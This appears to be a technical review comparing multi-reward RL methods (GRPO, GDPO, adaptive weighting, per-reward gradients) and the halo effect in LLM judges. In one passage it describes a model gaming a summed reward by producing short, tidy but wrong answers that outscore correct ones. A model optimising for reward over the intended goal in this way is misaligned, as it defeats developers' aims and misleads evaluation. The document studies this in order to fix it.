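The deep and contingent worlds differ mainly in what would happen if a developer trained a model differently, so the most direct evidence would come from training that targets one ability. A developer could make three copies of a model, train one on coding problems and another on maths problems, leave the third alone, and test all three on new questions. If coding practice raised coding scores by 15 points and maths scores by 14, the two would seem to share an ability. If it raised maths scores by only 1 point, the developer would have improved one ability almost independently of the other, which should be impossible in the deep world.

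This experiment could also show whether one skill helps another without the reverse being true. For example, coding practice might help with maths even if maths practice did nothing for coding. A table of correlations can't show this, because a correlation is the same in both directions.

The results would also help with the rotation problem. Raising only coding ability by 1 is mathematically the same as raising general ability and the contrast by 0.71 each. But the second description involves two changes, which must be exactly equal for maths ability to stay the same, while the first involves only one. If many kinds of training changed coding and maths separately, that would be a good reason to treat them as the basic abilities.

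Existing models offer weaker evidence of this kind. Hardy and colleagues compared models with and without a chat template, which they treat as a sign that a model was trained to follow instructions. Models with a template scored 1.82 units higher on the ability specific to IFEval, a test of following instructions, but 0.22 units lower on general ability. The comparison controlled for model size, other recorded kinds of training and differences between contributors, but developers chose which models to train this way, and those models may differ in other, unrecorded ways.

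Training can also move parts of a combined score in opposite directions, as in the maths experiment by Yuan and colleagues. But tidiness and brevity are easier to separate from mathematical skill than coding is. Kearns also suggests altering the circuits inside a model that are linked to an ability, which would test whether damaging one skill leaves the others intact.

Epoch AI proposes testing models on a new benchmark of something unusual that they have not seen in training, and checking whether the scores follow the general component. A strong correlation would be hard to explain if developers had to work on each ability separately. Such a test is hard to find because outsiders rarely know what a model's training data contained. The choice of benchmarks may also be biased, since tests on which leading models do badly tend to attract the most attention.

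## Whether training on separate rewards beats training on their sum

A developer who has saved the separate rewards can train on them instead of their sum. GRPO still needs a single advantage for each response, so the rewards have to be combined at some point. Researchers have tried combining them before calculating the advantage, after normalising each reward, or after computing a separate gradient or training a separate model for each reward.

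### What GRPO does to a sum

The usual method applies GRPO to the total reward, subtracting the group mean and dividing by the group standard deviation. With only two responses, this gives the same pair of advantages whenever the totals differ. *GDPO*, a paper by researchers at NVIDIA, shows this for two rewards that are each 0 or 1. The advantages are −0.7071 and 0.7071 whether the totals are 0 and 1, 0 and 2, or 1 and 2. (These figures use the sample standard deviation, which divides the sum of squared deviations by one less than the number of responses. Dividing by the number of responses, as in earlier examples, gives −1 and 1.) Adding the rewards discards information about which ones a response earned, and dividing by the standard deviation then removes the size of the difference between the totals.

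Without the division, the advantages again reflect the size of the lead. Totals of 0 and 1 give advantages of −0.5 and 0.5, and totals of 0 and 2 give −1 and 1. But when the NVIDIA researchers trained a small model to call software tools this way, an average of 0 per cent of its responses over five runs had the correct format, compared with 76 per cent when they kept the division.

### Normalising each reward first

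Their own method, GDPO, changes the order of the steps:

1. For each reward separately, subtract the group mean and divide by the group standard deviation.
2. Multiply the results by any weights and add them.
3. Normalise these sums over the whole batch of prompts.

The last step stops the advantages from growing as developers add rewards, and some runs without it failed to converge. Each group's advantages already average zero, so this step only divides them all by the same number across the batch, which preserves the relative differences between prompts. Before the last step, a response that wins on one reward gets an advantage of 0.71, and a response that wins on both gets 1.41.

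By the researchers' count, GDPO can produce many more distinct sets of advantages than GRPO. But it can still give responses with different reward profiles the same advantage. If two responses have the profiles (1,0) and (0,1), each gets 0.71 for one reward and −0.71 for the other, which sum to an advantage of zero, as with GRPO.

The advantages also add up to zero in the paper's example with three responses, where the first reward is (1,1,0) and the second is (0,0,1). The second reward is always 1 minus the first, so their normalised values are exact opposites and cancel when step 2 adds them. The paper presents this as a case where GDPO gives non-zero advantages, but that is true only of each reward separately. With two equally weighted rewards, the advantages cancel whenever every response in a group has the same total.

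With three rewards, equal totals can get different advantages. Suppose four responses earn one reward each:

| Response | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Reward 3 | GRPO advantage | GDPO advantage before step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.13 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.13 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.13 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.13 |

GDPO favours C and D because fewer responses earned their rewards. It gives them identical advantages, although they earned different rewards. If reward 1 is accuracy, GDPO also favours the two wrong answers over the two right ones.

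### Rarity as a weight

Dividing a reward by its standard deviation gives it a larger weight when it varies less. For a 0/1 reward in a group of 16 responses, the gap between success and failure after normalising is:

| Responses that earn the reward | Gap |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 2.2 |
| 8 | 1.9 |
| 12 | 2.2 |
| 15 | 4.0 |
| 16 | 0 |

A large weight makes sense when only one response has found the right answer, because that response is valuable, but the weight is just as large when only one response has failed. Suppose eight of the 16 answers are right, and every answer is tidy except one of the right ones. GRPO gives the right but untidy answer the same advantage as the wrong but tidy ones, because their totals are equal. GDPO gives it −2.78 and the wrong ones −0.72, so training discourages that right answer almost four times as strongly as each wrong one.

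GDPO, which normalises each reward before summing, and GRPO, which normalises the sum, give the same advantages up to one scale factor for the whole batch if the rewards all have the same standard deviation within each group and the correlations between them are the same in every group. Uncorrelated rewards with equal standard deviations meet these conditions. Separate normalisation can therefore help only by changing the relative weights of the rewards, or by giving more influence to prompts where the same responses score highest on the different rewards.

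### NVIDIA's results

The tool-calling experiment used two rewards, one for correct format and one for calling the right tools with the right inputs. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GDPO averaged 32.8 per cent accuracy over five runs, compared with 30.2 per cent for GRPO, and its average for correct format was 80.7 per cent, compared with 76.3. With a 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 40.9 per cent with GDPO and 39.2 per cent with GRPO.

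The correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and the format reward from 0 to 1, so correctness could change the total six times as much. GDPO removes this difference in scale. Some of its improvement in format may therefore come from giving format more weight, which a developer could also do by reweighting the sum. The experiment did not compare GDPO with a reweighted sum.

For mathematics, the researchers trained three models with one reward for a right answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens, then tested each on five benchmarks. GDPO had fewer overlong responses than GRPO in all 15 comparisons. It was more accurate in ten, less accurate in four, and tied in one. Its largest gain in accuracy over GRPO was on AIME, a set of hard competition problems, where a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 29.4 per cent, against 23.1 with GRPO. But the same model had scored 29.8 per cent before training,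 so GDPO mainly avoided the loss of accuracy seen with GRPO. It also cut the share of overlong responses on AIME from 91.5 to 6.5 per cent, which is useful if accuracy stays the same.

In the coding experiment with two rewards, GDPO passed more tests than GRPO on all four benchmarks, by 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points. With a third reward, for code that runs without errors, the two methods passed about the same share of tests, though GDPO still had fewer bugs and fewer overlong responses. Adding that reward lowered GDPO's pass rate on every benchmark but raised GRPO's on three of the four.

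### Tests by other teams

Researchers developing newer methods have used GDPO as a baseline. Liang, Zhong and colleagues (*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, 2026) tested it on science questions, tool calling, and helpfulness combined with safety. Fang, Zhao and colleagues (*ORPG*, 2026) tested it on helpfulness with safety, and on maths. Yuan and colleagues also tried it on the maths task where training on the sum had lowered accuracy.

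| Experiment | Measure | GRPO on the sum | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues, maths, Qwen3-4B | Accuracy | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Liang and colleagues, science, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | Average of format, accuracy and both together | 41.4 | 45.0 |
| Liang and colleagues, science, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Same average | 63.2 | 63.3 |
| Liang and colleagues, science, Qwen2.5-3B | Same average | 68.7 | 68.0 |
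| Liang and colleagues, tool calling, Qwen2.5-3B | Correct format | 64.4 | 93.8 |
| Liang and colleagues, tool calling, Qwen2.5-3B | Benchmark accuracy | 51.3 | 52.1 |
| Fang and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | Helpfulness | 5.11 | 5.17 |
| Fang and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | Harmlessness | 6.41 | 6.44 |

GDPO does clearly better in some of these experiments, but in others it does about the same or worse. Fang and colleagues ran a maths experiment three times, training models with rewards for correctness and brevity. Accuracy fell from about 65.5 per cent before training to an average of between 59.3 and 60.7 per cent after training with GRPO, GDPO or a later variant of GDPO.

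The number of rewards may also matter. In the tool-calling experiment by Liang and colleagues, the GDPO model's correctness fell clearly as the number of rewards rose from one to three. Something similar happened to GDPO in NVIDIA's coding experiment. One likely reason is that GDPO gives each new reward about as much influence as correctness, even if the reward hardly varies. In the tool-calling experiment, correctness under GRPO was fairly stable, but its format and length scores were much weaker than those of Liang and colleagues' own method.

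### When easy rewards crowd out a hard one

Yuan and colleagues argue that training on a fixed sum can keep a model stuck in bad behavior. In the run described at the start, where the total rose while accuracy fell, the model had learned to write short, tidy, wrong answers with the profile (0,1,1). Such an answer scores 2 points, while a right answer that misses the other two objectives scores only 1.

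This habit can then make accuracy harder to recover. In GRPO, the accuracy reward has an effect only if a group contains both right and wrong responses. Yuan and colleagues used groups of eight. If all problems were equally hard, the fall in accuracy from 0.258 to 0.090 in that run would have raised the share of groups with no right answer from about 9 to 47 per cent. In those groups, the advantages depend only on format and length.

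To prevent this, Yuan and colleagues change the weights during training. For each reward they keep a running average, its standard deviation and its latest change, and combine them as follows:

shortfall = softplus(5 × (average of all rewards − average of this reward))

volatility = 1 + standard deviation ÷ average of this reward

stagnation = softplus(−5 × latest change in the average)

weight = number of rewards × (shortfall × volatility × stagnation) ÷ (sum of these products over all rewards)

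Softplus(x) is ln(1 + eˣ), which is close to zero when x is very negative and close to x when x is large. A reward therefore gets a large weight if its average is low, unstable or not improving.

Suppose every score is 0 or 1, and the averages have levelled off at 0.09 for accuracy and 0.94 each for format and length. The weights are then 2.87 for accuracy and about 0.06 for each of the others. A wrong answer that meets the format and length objectives now earns 0.13 points instead of 2, while a right answer that fails both earns 2.87 instead of 1.

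Here are the averages over three maths benchmarks for Qwen3-4B:

| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length | Average of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| GRPO, equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| GRPO, adaptive weights | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.7 |
| GDPO, equal weights | 52.5 | 86.2 | 85.8 | 74.9 |
| GDPO, adaptive weights | 57.2 | 66.4 | 65.8 | 63.1 |

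The fixed sum has the best average in the last column, so it is the better choice for someone who values format and length as much as accuracy. Someone who mainly wants correct answers should not prefer it, but they should not have chosen equal weights either. The result therefore shows that equal weights were a poor choice for getting correct answers, and only partly that adding the rewards was.

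Yuan and colleagues tried a fixed sum that favoured accuracy, with weights of 1.5, 0.75 and 0.75. Accuracy was 45.9 per cent, better than with equal weights but well below the untrained model. Under these weights, a right answer that fails the other two objectives scores 1.5, the same as a wrong answer that meets both. The researchers don't report a fixed sum in which accuracy outweighs the other two rewards combined, such as the 4-2-1 weights discussed earlier. That would have been a fairer test of whether the weights need to change during training.

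Another comparison suggests that GRPO's normalisation was part of the problem. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm, compares a response's reward with a learned prediction of that reward instead of with the rewards of other responses to the same prompt. When the model was trained with PPO on the same equally weighted sum, its accuracy was 54.3 per cent, almost 17 points higher than with GRPO and slightly higher than with GDPO.

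The exact gains are uncertain because the main tables report single runs. When Yuan and colleagues varied the settings of their adaptive method, accuracy ranged from 54.5 to 60.7 per cent, and the default settings scored highest. One of the three benchmarks has only 30 different problems, so a single problem can change the average accuracy by about one point. Even the worst setting scored far above the 37.5 per cent that GRPO reached with the equally weighted sum, but slightly below the untrained model.

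Adaptive weights helped less when the rewards were highly correlated. With scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, they raised the overall average by only about half a point. They helped much more when a model had to answer questions and cite sources. On one set of questions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 14.8 for correctness with the fixed sum and 65.3 with adaptive weights, and its citation score rose too. Citing a relevant document is easier than answering the question, and in one example the model cited a document containing the name it needed but never gave the name.

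### Reducing the weight of objectives already met

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, keep GDPO's separate normalisation but add a correction for rewards that are nearly at their maximum. They multiply each weight by

(1 − average reward as a share of its possible range)^strength

A strength of 0 gives ordinary GDPO. In the group where half the answers are right and 15 of 16 are tidy, if the whole batch has the same averages, a strength of 1 gives accuracy a weight of 0.5 and format a weight of 0.0625. The right but untidy answer now has an advantage of 0.5 × 0.97 − 0.0625 × 3.75, or about 0.25, while the wrong answers get −0.47. The right but untidy answer's advantage is positive at any strength above about 0.65.

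Wang and colleagues prove a general formula for the strength at which an advantage changes sign. In their maths experiments, the method was more accurate than GDPO in 12 of 15 benchmark comparisons. They trained each version only once for the main comparisons, so small differences may be due to chance.

The rule assumes that an objective with a low average reward can still be improved. If a fifth of the reference answers are wrong, even a model that always answers correctly will get an average accuracy reward of only about 0.8. The rule will then keep giving weight to accuracy even though the model can't become more accurate. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the distance to the maximum reward may not match how much a model can improve. The rule also doesn't guarantee that an objective already met will stay met after its weight falls.

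### Rewards that depend on a right answer

A simpler way to stop brevity from competing with accuracy is to reward brevity only in right answers. *GDPO* calls this conditioning one reward on another:

conditional length reward = 1 if the answer is short and right, and 0 otherwise

This also makes the sum easier to interpret. Two 0/1 rewards now have only three possible profiles, (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1), with totals of 0, 1 and 2. The total therefore determines the profile, and a wrong answer can never tie with a right one. The total no longer shows whether a wrong answer was short, but that matters little if nobody wants short wrong answers.

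The NVIDIA researchers first tried reducing the weight of the ordinary length reward, but lowering it from 1 to 0.5 barely changed how often the model exceeded the limit with either GRPO or GDPO. With GRPO, this is partly because only length varies within a group when the answers to a problem are all right or all wrong. Halving the weight of length then halves both the differences in the totals and their standard deviation, so the advantages stay the same. GDPO applies the weights after normalising, so its insensitivity needs another explanation. The researchers point out that length is much easier to improve than accuracy.

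Averaging their results for a 7-billion-parameter model over the five maths benchmarks gives:

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Responses over the limit (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0 | 54.2 |
| GRPO, ordinary length reward | 68.3 | 0.9 |
| GDPO, ordinary length reward | 68.9 | 0.2 |
| GRPO, conditional length reward | 68.3 | 10.7 |
| GDPO, conditional length reward | 70.3 | 4.9 |

The conditional reward allowed longer responses, but average accuracy rose only with GDPO. This difference must come from how GDPO scales the rewards and the prompts, because under the conditional reward no two profiles have equal totals for GDPO to tell apart. GDPO therefore seems useful here as a way of reweighting rewards, whether or not it preserves information that the sum has lost.

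Making one reward conditional on another can also make it too rare to help. If a model earns the length reward only when its answer is right, and its answers are almost never right, it learns little about brevity. That may be acceptable for length, but it would be a problem for a reward meant to help the model reach the answer, such as one for showing its working.

### One gradient for each reward

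The methods described so far combine the rewards into one advantage. Fang and colleagues keep the rewards separate until the next stage, where they calculate a gradient for each one. A reward's gradient is the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters would raise that reward fastest.

Keeping the gradients separate and then adding them has little effect, because their sum is the same as the gradient from the summed advantages, apart from a limit that training places on large changes. To get a different result, the method has to combine the gradients in some other way.

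Suppose a model has two parameters. The accuracy gradient is (1, 0), and the brevity gradient is (−1, 2). Their sum is (0, 2), and a step in that direction doesn't improve accuracy. When accuracy has priority, Fang and colleagues remove the part of the brevity gradient that opposes the accuracy gradient, leaving (0, 2). Adding this to the accuracy gradient gives (1, 2), which improves both objectives. When neither objective has priority, Fang and colleagues remove the part of each gradient that opposes the other.

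Even when two gradients do not conflict, one may be much larger and dominate the sum. The method then partly evens out their sizes, more so when they point in similar directions, and keeps the overall size of the update unchanged.

In the experiment on helpfulness and harmlessness, the main problem was again the rewards' relative weight, and evening out the sizes of their gradients mattered most. The full method scored 5.59 and 6.90. It scored 5.56 and 6.86 without the rule for conflicts, and 5.21 and 6.71 without the rule for sizes, hardly better than adding the gradients directly (5.19 and 6.70). Conflicts were rare, and the researchers observed them only late in training.

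In mathematics, the full method reached 66.7 per cent accuracy, about a point above the untrained model, and used 19 per cent fewer tokens. The other methods wrote much shorter responses, but their accuracy ended well below the untrained model's. The new method calculates the length advantage only among right answers and sets it to zero for wrong ones. Some of its lead in accuracy may come from this condition, which GRPO or GDPO could also use.

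### One policy for each reward

Liang and colleagues wait to combine the rewards until the model writes its response. They train one version of the model for each reward, and another to imitate responses that fail on any reward. All the versions share one network, but each has its own short prefix, a list of learned numbers that changes how the network behaves.

Every version of the model scores each possible next token. To choose a token, the program adds the good versions' scores, multiplied by chosen weights, and subtracts a multiple of the bad version's scores. A developer can therefore change the priorities by changing the weights, without retraining the model. In a tool-calling test, responses were most accurate when the correctness version had the largest weight, and best formatted when the format version did.

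This flexibility requires more computation and memory as the number of rewards grows. With three rewards, the program has to run four versions for every token, although they can run at the same time. The separation is also incomplete, because training for each reward changes the shared network.

On science questions, the new method beat GDPO by 17.8 points with DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, by 8.0 with Qwen2.5-1.5B and by 1.3 with Qwen2.5-3B. The 8.0-point lead appears to contain an error. On one of the two benchmarks, the paper gives the new method an average of 58.45, but the three scores it averages are 87.95, 29.24 and 25.67, which give 47.62. Using 47.62 instead reduces the lead to about 2.6 points. Much of the 17.8-point lead comes from format. On the harder benchmark, 81 per cent of the new method's responses had the correct format, against 26 per cent for GDPO, while accuracy was 33 per cent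 against 28.

### A fixed order of priorities

A developer may decide that no gain in brevity can make up for a wrong answer. Jang, Campos and Qi (2026), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation*, build this kind of priority into training. They first train specialist models for different rewards. A student model then writes responses, and a program checks each response against the objectives in order of priority. The student learns to imitate the token choices of the specialist for the first objective that the response fails. For example, it learns from the specialist in correct reasoning when its answer is wrong, even if the answer is also too long, and from the specialist in brevity when its answer is right and well reasoned but too long.

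This avoids one cause of the trap that Yuan and colleagues describe. If every answer in a group is wrong, the accuracy reward has no effect in GRPO or GDPO, but here each answer gets a teacher because it fails the accuracy check. Another rule removes any part of a teacher's correction that conflicts with a higher-priority specialist.

Jang and colleagues tested the method on models with about 30 billion parameters, measuring how much of each specialist's improvement the student kept. With four specialists, the student kept about 90 per cent of the gains in accuracy and correct reasoning, while the next best method they tested kept about 57 per cent. The baselines included GDPO with accuracy weighted up to 25 times as heavily as the other rewards. The result is hard for others to check because the training data and the starting model are private. The developer also has to train every specialist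 before training the student. The order of the objectives reduces the gains for those at the bottom. With two specialists, the student kept all the gains in accuracy and reasoning quality but only 47 per cent of the gain in conciseness.

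## Whether separately scored criteria are independent measurements

Training on separate rewards helps only if each reward measures the objective it is named after. A program that counts tokens measures only length, but no program can reliably measure clarity or sound reasoning, so developers have human or language-model judges score them. A judge that favors an answer overall may raise all its scores, including those for qualities the answer lacks.

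### The halo effect

Edward Thorndike described the halo effect in 1920, after finding that army officers' ratings of their men's physique, intelligence, leadership and character were too strongly correlated to be separate judgements. An officer who thought well of a man tended to rate him highly on everything.

A strong correlation doesn't prove a halo effect, because good qualities often go together. Suppose true accuracy and true style are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. A judge adds the same overall impression to both scores, and this impression also has a variance of 1 and is unrelated to either quality. Each score then has a variance of 2 and their covariance is 1, so their correlation is 0.5. A judge with no halo effect would produce the same correlation if true accuracy and true style had a correlation of 0.5.

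The two cases have different consequences for training. Suppose half of a response's style leaks into its accuracy score, and the developer gives both scores a weight of 1. Then

accuracy score + style score = true accuracy + 1.5 × true style

The model gets more reward for style than for accuracy, although the recorded weights are equal. Even if the recorded style weight were zero, style would still have an effective weight of 0.5. A real correlation between the two qualities would not change the effective weights in this way.

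To measure halo, researchers estimate the score a response should get on each criterion and subtract it from the actual score to get a residual. One common method, the many-facet Rasch model, calculates the expected score from the quality of the response, the severity of the judge and the difficulty of the criterion. If a judge's residuals for accuracy and style tend to be high on the same responses, something beyond the estimated quality is raising both scores. Residual halo is the average correlation between residuals over all pairs of criteria.

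### An audit of essay judges

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) measured residual halo in 12 language models from four providers. Sunkavalli pre-registered the study, fixing its hypotheses and rules before data collection. The models scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, a Brazilian school-leaving exam, and 1,400 English essays from the ASAP collection. The ENEM rubric has five criteria, each worth up to 200 points.

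On the ENEM essays, residual halo averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. Sunkavalli compared the judges with trained people who had scored separate traits in two sets of the English essays. Their residual halo was 0.07 or less in one set and 0.26 in the other. The judges' average exceeded the pooled human figure of 0.148 by slightly more than the required margin of 0.10, which was set in advance.

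This compared models on Portuguese essays with people on English ones. Sunkavalli therefore had 11 of the models score the same traits of the same English essays as the people, and analysed all the scores together:

| Essay set | Residual halo of the models | Median of the models | Residual halo of the two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP set 7 | 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| ASAP set 8 | 0.27 to 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

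The second comparison reversed the result, and most of the models showed less halo than either person. Sunkavalli calls the question unresolved, partly because this comparison was not in the original plan and followed a result that a reviewer had questioned.

The human figures rose even though the people's scores had not changed. One likely reason is that the method estimates an essay's quality from all the raters' scores. With only two raters, each person's scores supply half the evidence, so the method counts much of the halo as real quality and subtracts it. In a simple version with four traits, where a rater's overall impression varies as much as the separate errors on each trait, the same rater has a residual halo of about 0.27 when the analysis includes two raters and 0.47 when it includes 13. An impression that all the raters share would not appear as halo.

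The 12 models differed far more in severity than in how well their scores correlated with the human scores. On a 1,000-point scale, the most lenient model scored ENEM essays 30 points above the human reference on average, and the strictest scored them 189 points below it. The correlations ranged only from 0.47 to 0.56. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the essays 133 points lower on average than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A constant shift like this cancels out when one judge scores a whole GRPO group, but it could make a model seem to get worse if a developer compares its profiles from before and after an update to the judge.

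### Five criteria that behave like one

In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) asked whether a judge's overall verdict follows from its scores on the criteria. They used Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions from Chatbot Arena. The judge compares each answer with one from a reference model, scores the difference on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then gives an overall verdict.

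The researchers predicted the verdict from the five scores, first with a weighted sum, then with the scores' squares and products added. The table gives the share of variance in the verdicts that the better prediction left unexplained.

| Judge | Unexplained variance (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.6 |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9 |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6 |
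| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5 |

The unexplained part may come from a hidden sixth criterion, from randomness, or from verdicts the program could not read, which it recorded as "no preference" whatever the five scores were. Repeating each judgement several times would help to separate these causes, because a hidden criterion should push the verdict toward the same answer each time. All these judges are older models, and current ones may follow a rubric more closely.

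Most pairs of criteria had rank correlations above 0.93, a pattern Feuer and colleagues call factor collapse. Two components with a correlation of 0.93 have a variance inflation factor of 7.4, so an analyst would struggle to tell how much correctness counted compared with completeness.

Sometimes only some of the criteria collapse together. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), an earlier paper led by Feuer, applied factor analysis to 12,000 judgements by GPT-4o on the same benchmark. Correctness, completeness and style all had loadings of at least 0.8 on one factor. The full set of loadings implies a correlation of about 0.81 between correctness and style, but almost none between correctness and conciseness. Some of the correlation between correctness and style may be real, since a model that writes well may also be right more often, but the judge's scores alone can't show how much.

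Converting the verdicts into a Bradley-Terry ranking makes the benchmark look much more orderly. The five criteria explained 99.8 per cent of the variance in the ranking scores. Feuer and colleagues argue that the conversion hides the uncertainty in the verdicts. Some of the improvement is expected, since combining hundreds of verdicts partly cancels random errors. A developer who uses single verdicts as training rewards doesn't get that benefit.

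### Judging one criterion at a time

A judge may be less influenced by its overall impression if it scores each criterion in a separate request. In an exploratory test by Sunkavalli with six cheaper models, separate scoring reduced the median residual halo from 0.31 to 0.16, and halo fell for five of the six. More random error would also lower the correlation, but the variance specific to each criterion would have to more than double to explain the whole fall. Feuer and colleagues also scored criteria separately and found that the scores changed considerably but the ranking of the models did not.

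Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) made a larger comparison in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, using 5,003 response-criterion pairs that people had already scored. The responses included essays, chatbot replies and chemistry answers. Three inexpensive language models judged every pair twice, first with one request per criterion and then with one request per response. The study also included two classifiers that return probabilities without an explanation.

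The main conclusions were the same whether the judges scored one criterion at a time or the whole rubric together. On all seven sets of responses with graded scales, the judges agreed more with one another than with the human scores. On the most confident errors of Jev, one of the classifiers, the language models repeated its wrong answer 96.0 per cent of the time when judging one criterion at a time and 96.8 per cent when judging the whole rubric. Independent errors would have matched about half the time. Separate requests therefore did little to remove the judges' shared errors, which residual halo can also miss.

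Judging one criterion at a time took 4.9 times as many requests as judging the whole rubric at once, but cost only 1.23 to 1.82 times as much, depending on the model. Most of the cost comes from the text the judge generates, mainly reasoning, and judging the whole rubric at once cut that text by only about a third. Separate requests can also make some judgements worse. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes work by Zhang in which judges that saw the whole rubric did better on tasks where completeness mattered. A judge that checks one item at a time may not notice what the answer leaves out.

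### When reliability describes the sample

Some researchers assess judges with reliability statistics from educational testing, many of which require no correct answers. One of them, KR-20, measures how consistently a set of 0/1 marks ranks the responses:

KR-20 = K ÷ (K − 1) × (1 − sum of p(1 − p) ÷ variance of the totals)

K is the number of criteria, and p is the share of responses that earn the mark for a given criterion. The result is high when responses that earn one mark tend to earn the others too. A judge that relied only on its overall impression, giving each response either every mark or none, would get a perfect 1. The halo effect can therefore make a judge look more reliable.

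KR-20 also depends heavily on the responses being marked. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 as a judge of 180 short science answers, each marked against a checklist of ten claims. Zhu built each answer to include a random selection of the claims, so the correct marks were known. The judge got 4.7 per cent of the marks wrong, but KR-20 was 0.522 for its marks and 0.523 for the correct ones, so a perfect judge would have looked no more reliable.

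In simulations with the same error rate, changing only how much the answers varied in quality moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68. Haiku's errors clustered within responses and questions, which also raised KR-20. The average on the real answers was 0.52, whereas independent errors at the same rates would have given 0.47.

Other ways of assessing judges also depend on the material. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), the agreement scores of 21 judges spanned 13.5 percentage points on one benchmark and 60.4 on another. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) found that among ten leading models, differences between the models accounted for only 1.9 to 4.2 per cent of the variance on three of four question sets. A judge that easily separates strong systems from weak ones may therefore be much less useful for ranking the strongest.

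### Failures with more than one cause

Sorting failures by cause also splits a combined result, and the split can depend on the order in which the judge's findings are checked. Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, studied why 12 language models failed at school maths problems in 11 languages. The judge, Claude Sonnet 5, checked each answer for evidence of several faults. The two main faults were "Compositional Collapse", in which a model identifies a necessary detail but later drops or misuses it, and "Reasoning Drift", in which it starts correctly but then makes an error that spoils later steps.

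A program gave each failure one label by checking for the faults in a fixed order and stopping at the first match. Collapse was checked first, and it appeared to be the most common failure in every model. But about half of the 1,546 failures had evidence of more than one fault:

| Evidence found | Share of failures (%) |
|---|---|
| Collapse only | 26.4 |
| Collapse and Drift | 49.2 |
| Drift only | 14.9 |
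| None of the named faults | 8.5 |

The remaining 1 per cent or so involved badly formatted answers. The share of all failures labelled Collapse is 76.4 per cent when Collapse is checked first and 26.4 per cent when it is checked last. Swapping the checks for Collapse and Drift made Drift the most common label in 11 of the 12 models. Collecting more failures of the same kind would not show which order is right.

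Dividing each overlap equally, as the Shapley value would, gives Collapse about 51 per cent and Drift about 40 per cent, but equal division is also a convention. A developer can avoid choosing a convention by reporting the evidence for each fault separately. About 76 per cent of failures had evidence of Collapse and 65 per cent had evidence of Drift. These add up to more than 100 per cent because many failures had evidence of both.

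Some of this overlap follows from the definitions. A model that reads a detail correctly and then forgets it has also started well and gone wrong later, so even a perfect judge would often find both faults. To check whether the judge was also making errors, Beesetty asked native speakers to review a sample of the answers. Their agreement with the judge, measured by kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), was 0.93 on whether an answer was correct, but only 0.09 on whether a wrong answer showed Collapse.

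A second group of speakers agreed fairly well with the first group on how to apply the category (kappa 0.66 on the cases that both could decide). Beesetty then gave Claude Sonnet 5 the instructions written for the speakers, and its agreement with the second group rose from 0.15 to 0.64 on the same answers. Most of the disagreement therefore came from the original prompt. It used a broader definition and asked for evidence of every fault in every answer, which may have encouraged the judge to find faults.

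Faulty questions also caused some of the disagreement. In two problems, the Bengali and Chinese translations left out the fact that one character's puppies had spots. The reference answer was 89 per cent, but the correct answer to the translated question was 11 per cent. The judge recorded Collapse in 27 of 32 answers to these versions, whereas the two groups of speakers recorded it in 4 and 8. The study used only eight types of problem, so its percentages may not apply to other tasks. However, anyone who sorts failures with ordered checks can test for the same issue by changing the order.

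### Telling a real correlation from a halo

The most direct way to check whether a judge scores criteria independently is to compare its scores with gold labels, which are trusted scores for each criterion. Suppose 200 responses have the same gold label for style, but only half are labeled accurate. If the judge gives the accurate ones an average style score of 8 and the others 6, accuracy is affecting its style scores. This check works even if accuracy and style usually go together, as long as the sample includes enough responses that are good at one and bad at the other.

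Gold labels can also show where a judge goes wrong. In Zhu's data, Haiku gave credit for 10.4 per cent of absent claims but missed only 0.1 per cent of those present. Five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so a developer would know which items to rewrite first. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a judge with a recall of 0.70 for brevity and 0.14 for verbosity, a difference that one overall score would hide.

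Even a small set of labels can be enough to identify a useless judge. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) builds 49 test cases covering five regulatory criteria and points out that a judge that approves every response is perfectly consistent but detects no violations. However, 49 cases would be too few to measure a slight halo effect.

The gold labels may have a halo of their own if the same person scored every criterion. Rao and Callison-Burch report a correlation of 0.94 between the scores for correctness and overall helpfulness in HelpSteer2, a public collection of human ratings. Having a different person label each criterion would reduce this risk. Another option is to build responses with known properties, as Zhu did. If each claim is included at random and at the same rate in every response, the true marks are uncorrelated, so any correlation in the judge's marks beyond chance must come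 from the judge.

Developers can also change a response on one criterion and have the judge score both versions, which applies the idea of single-attribute pairs to judges. For example, the average changes over many responses might be:

| Change to the response | Accuracy score | Style score |
|---|---|---|
| Add a factual error but keep the style | −4 | −1 |
| Make the layout untidy but keep the content | −2 | −4 |

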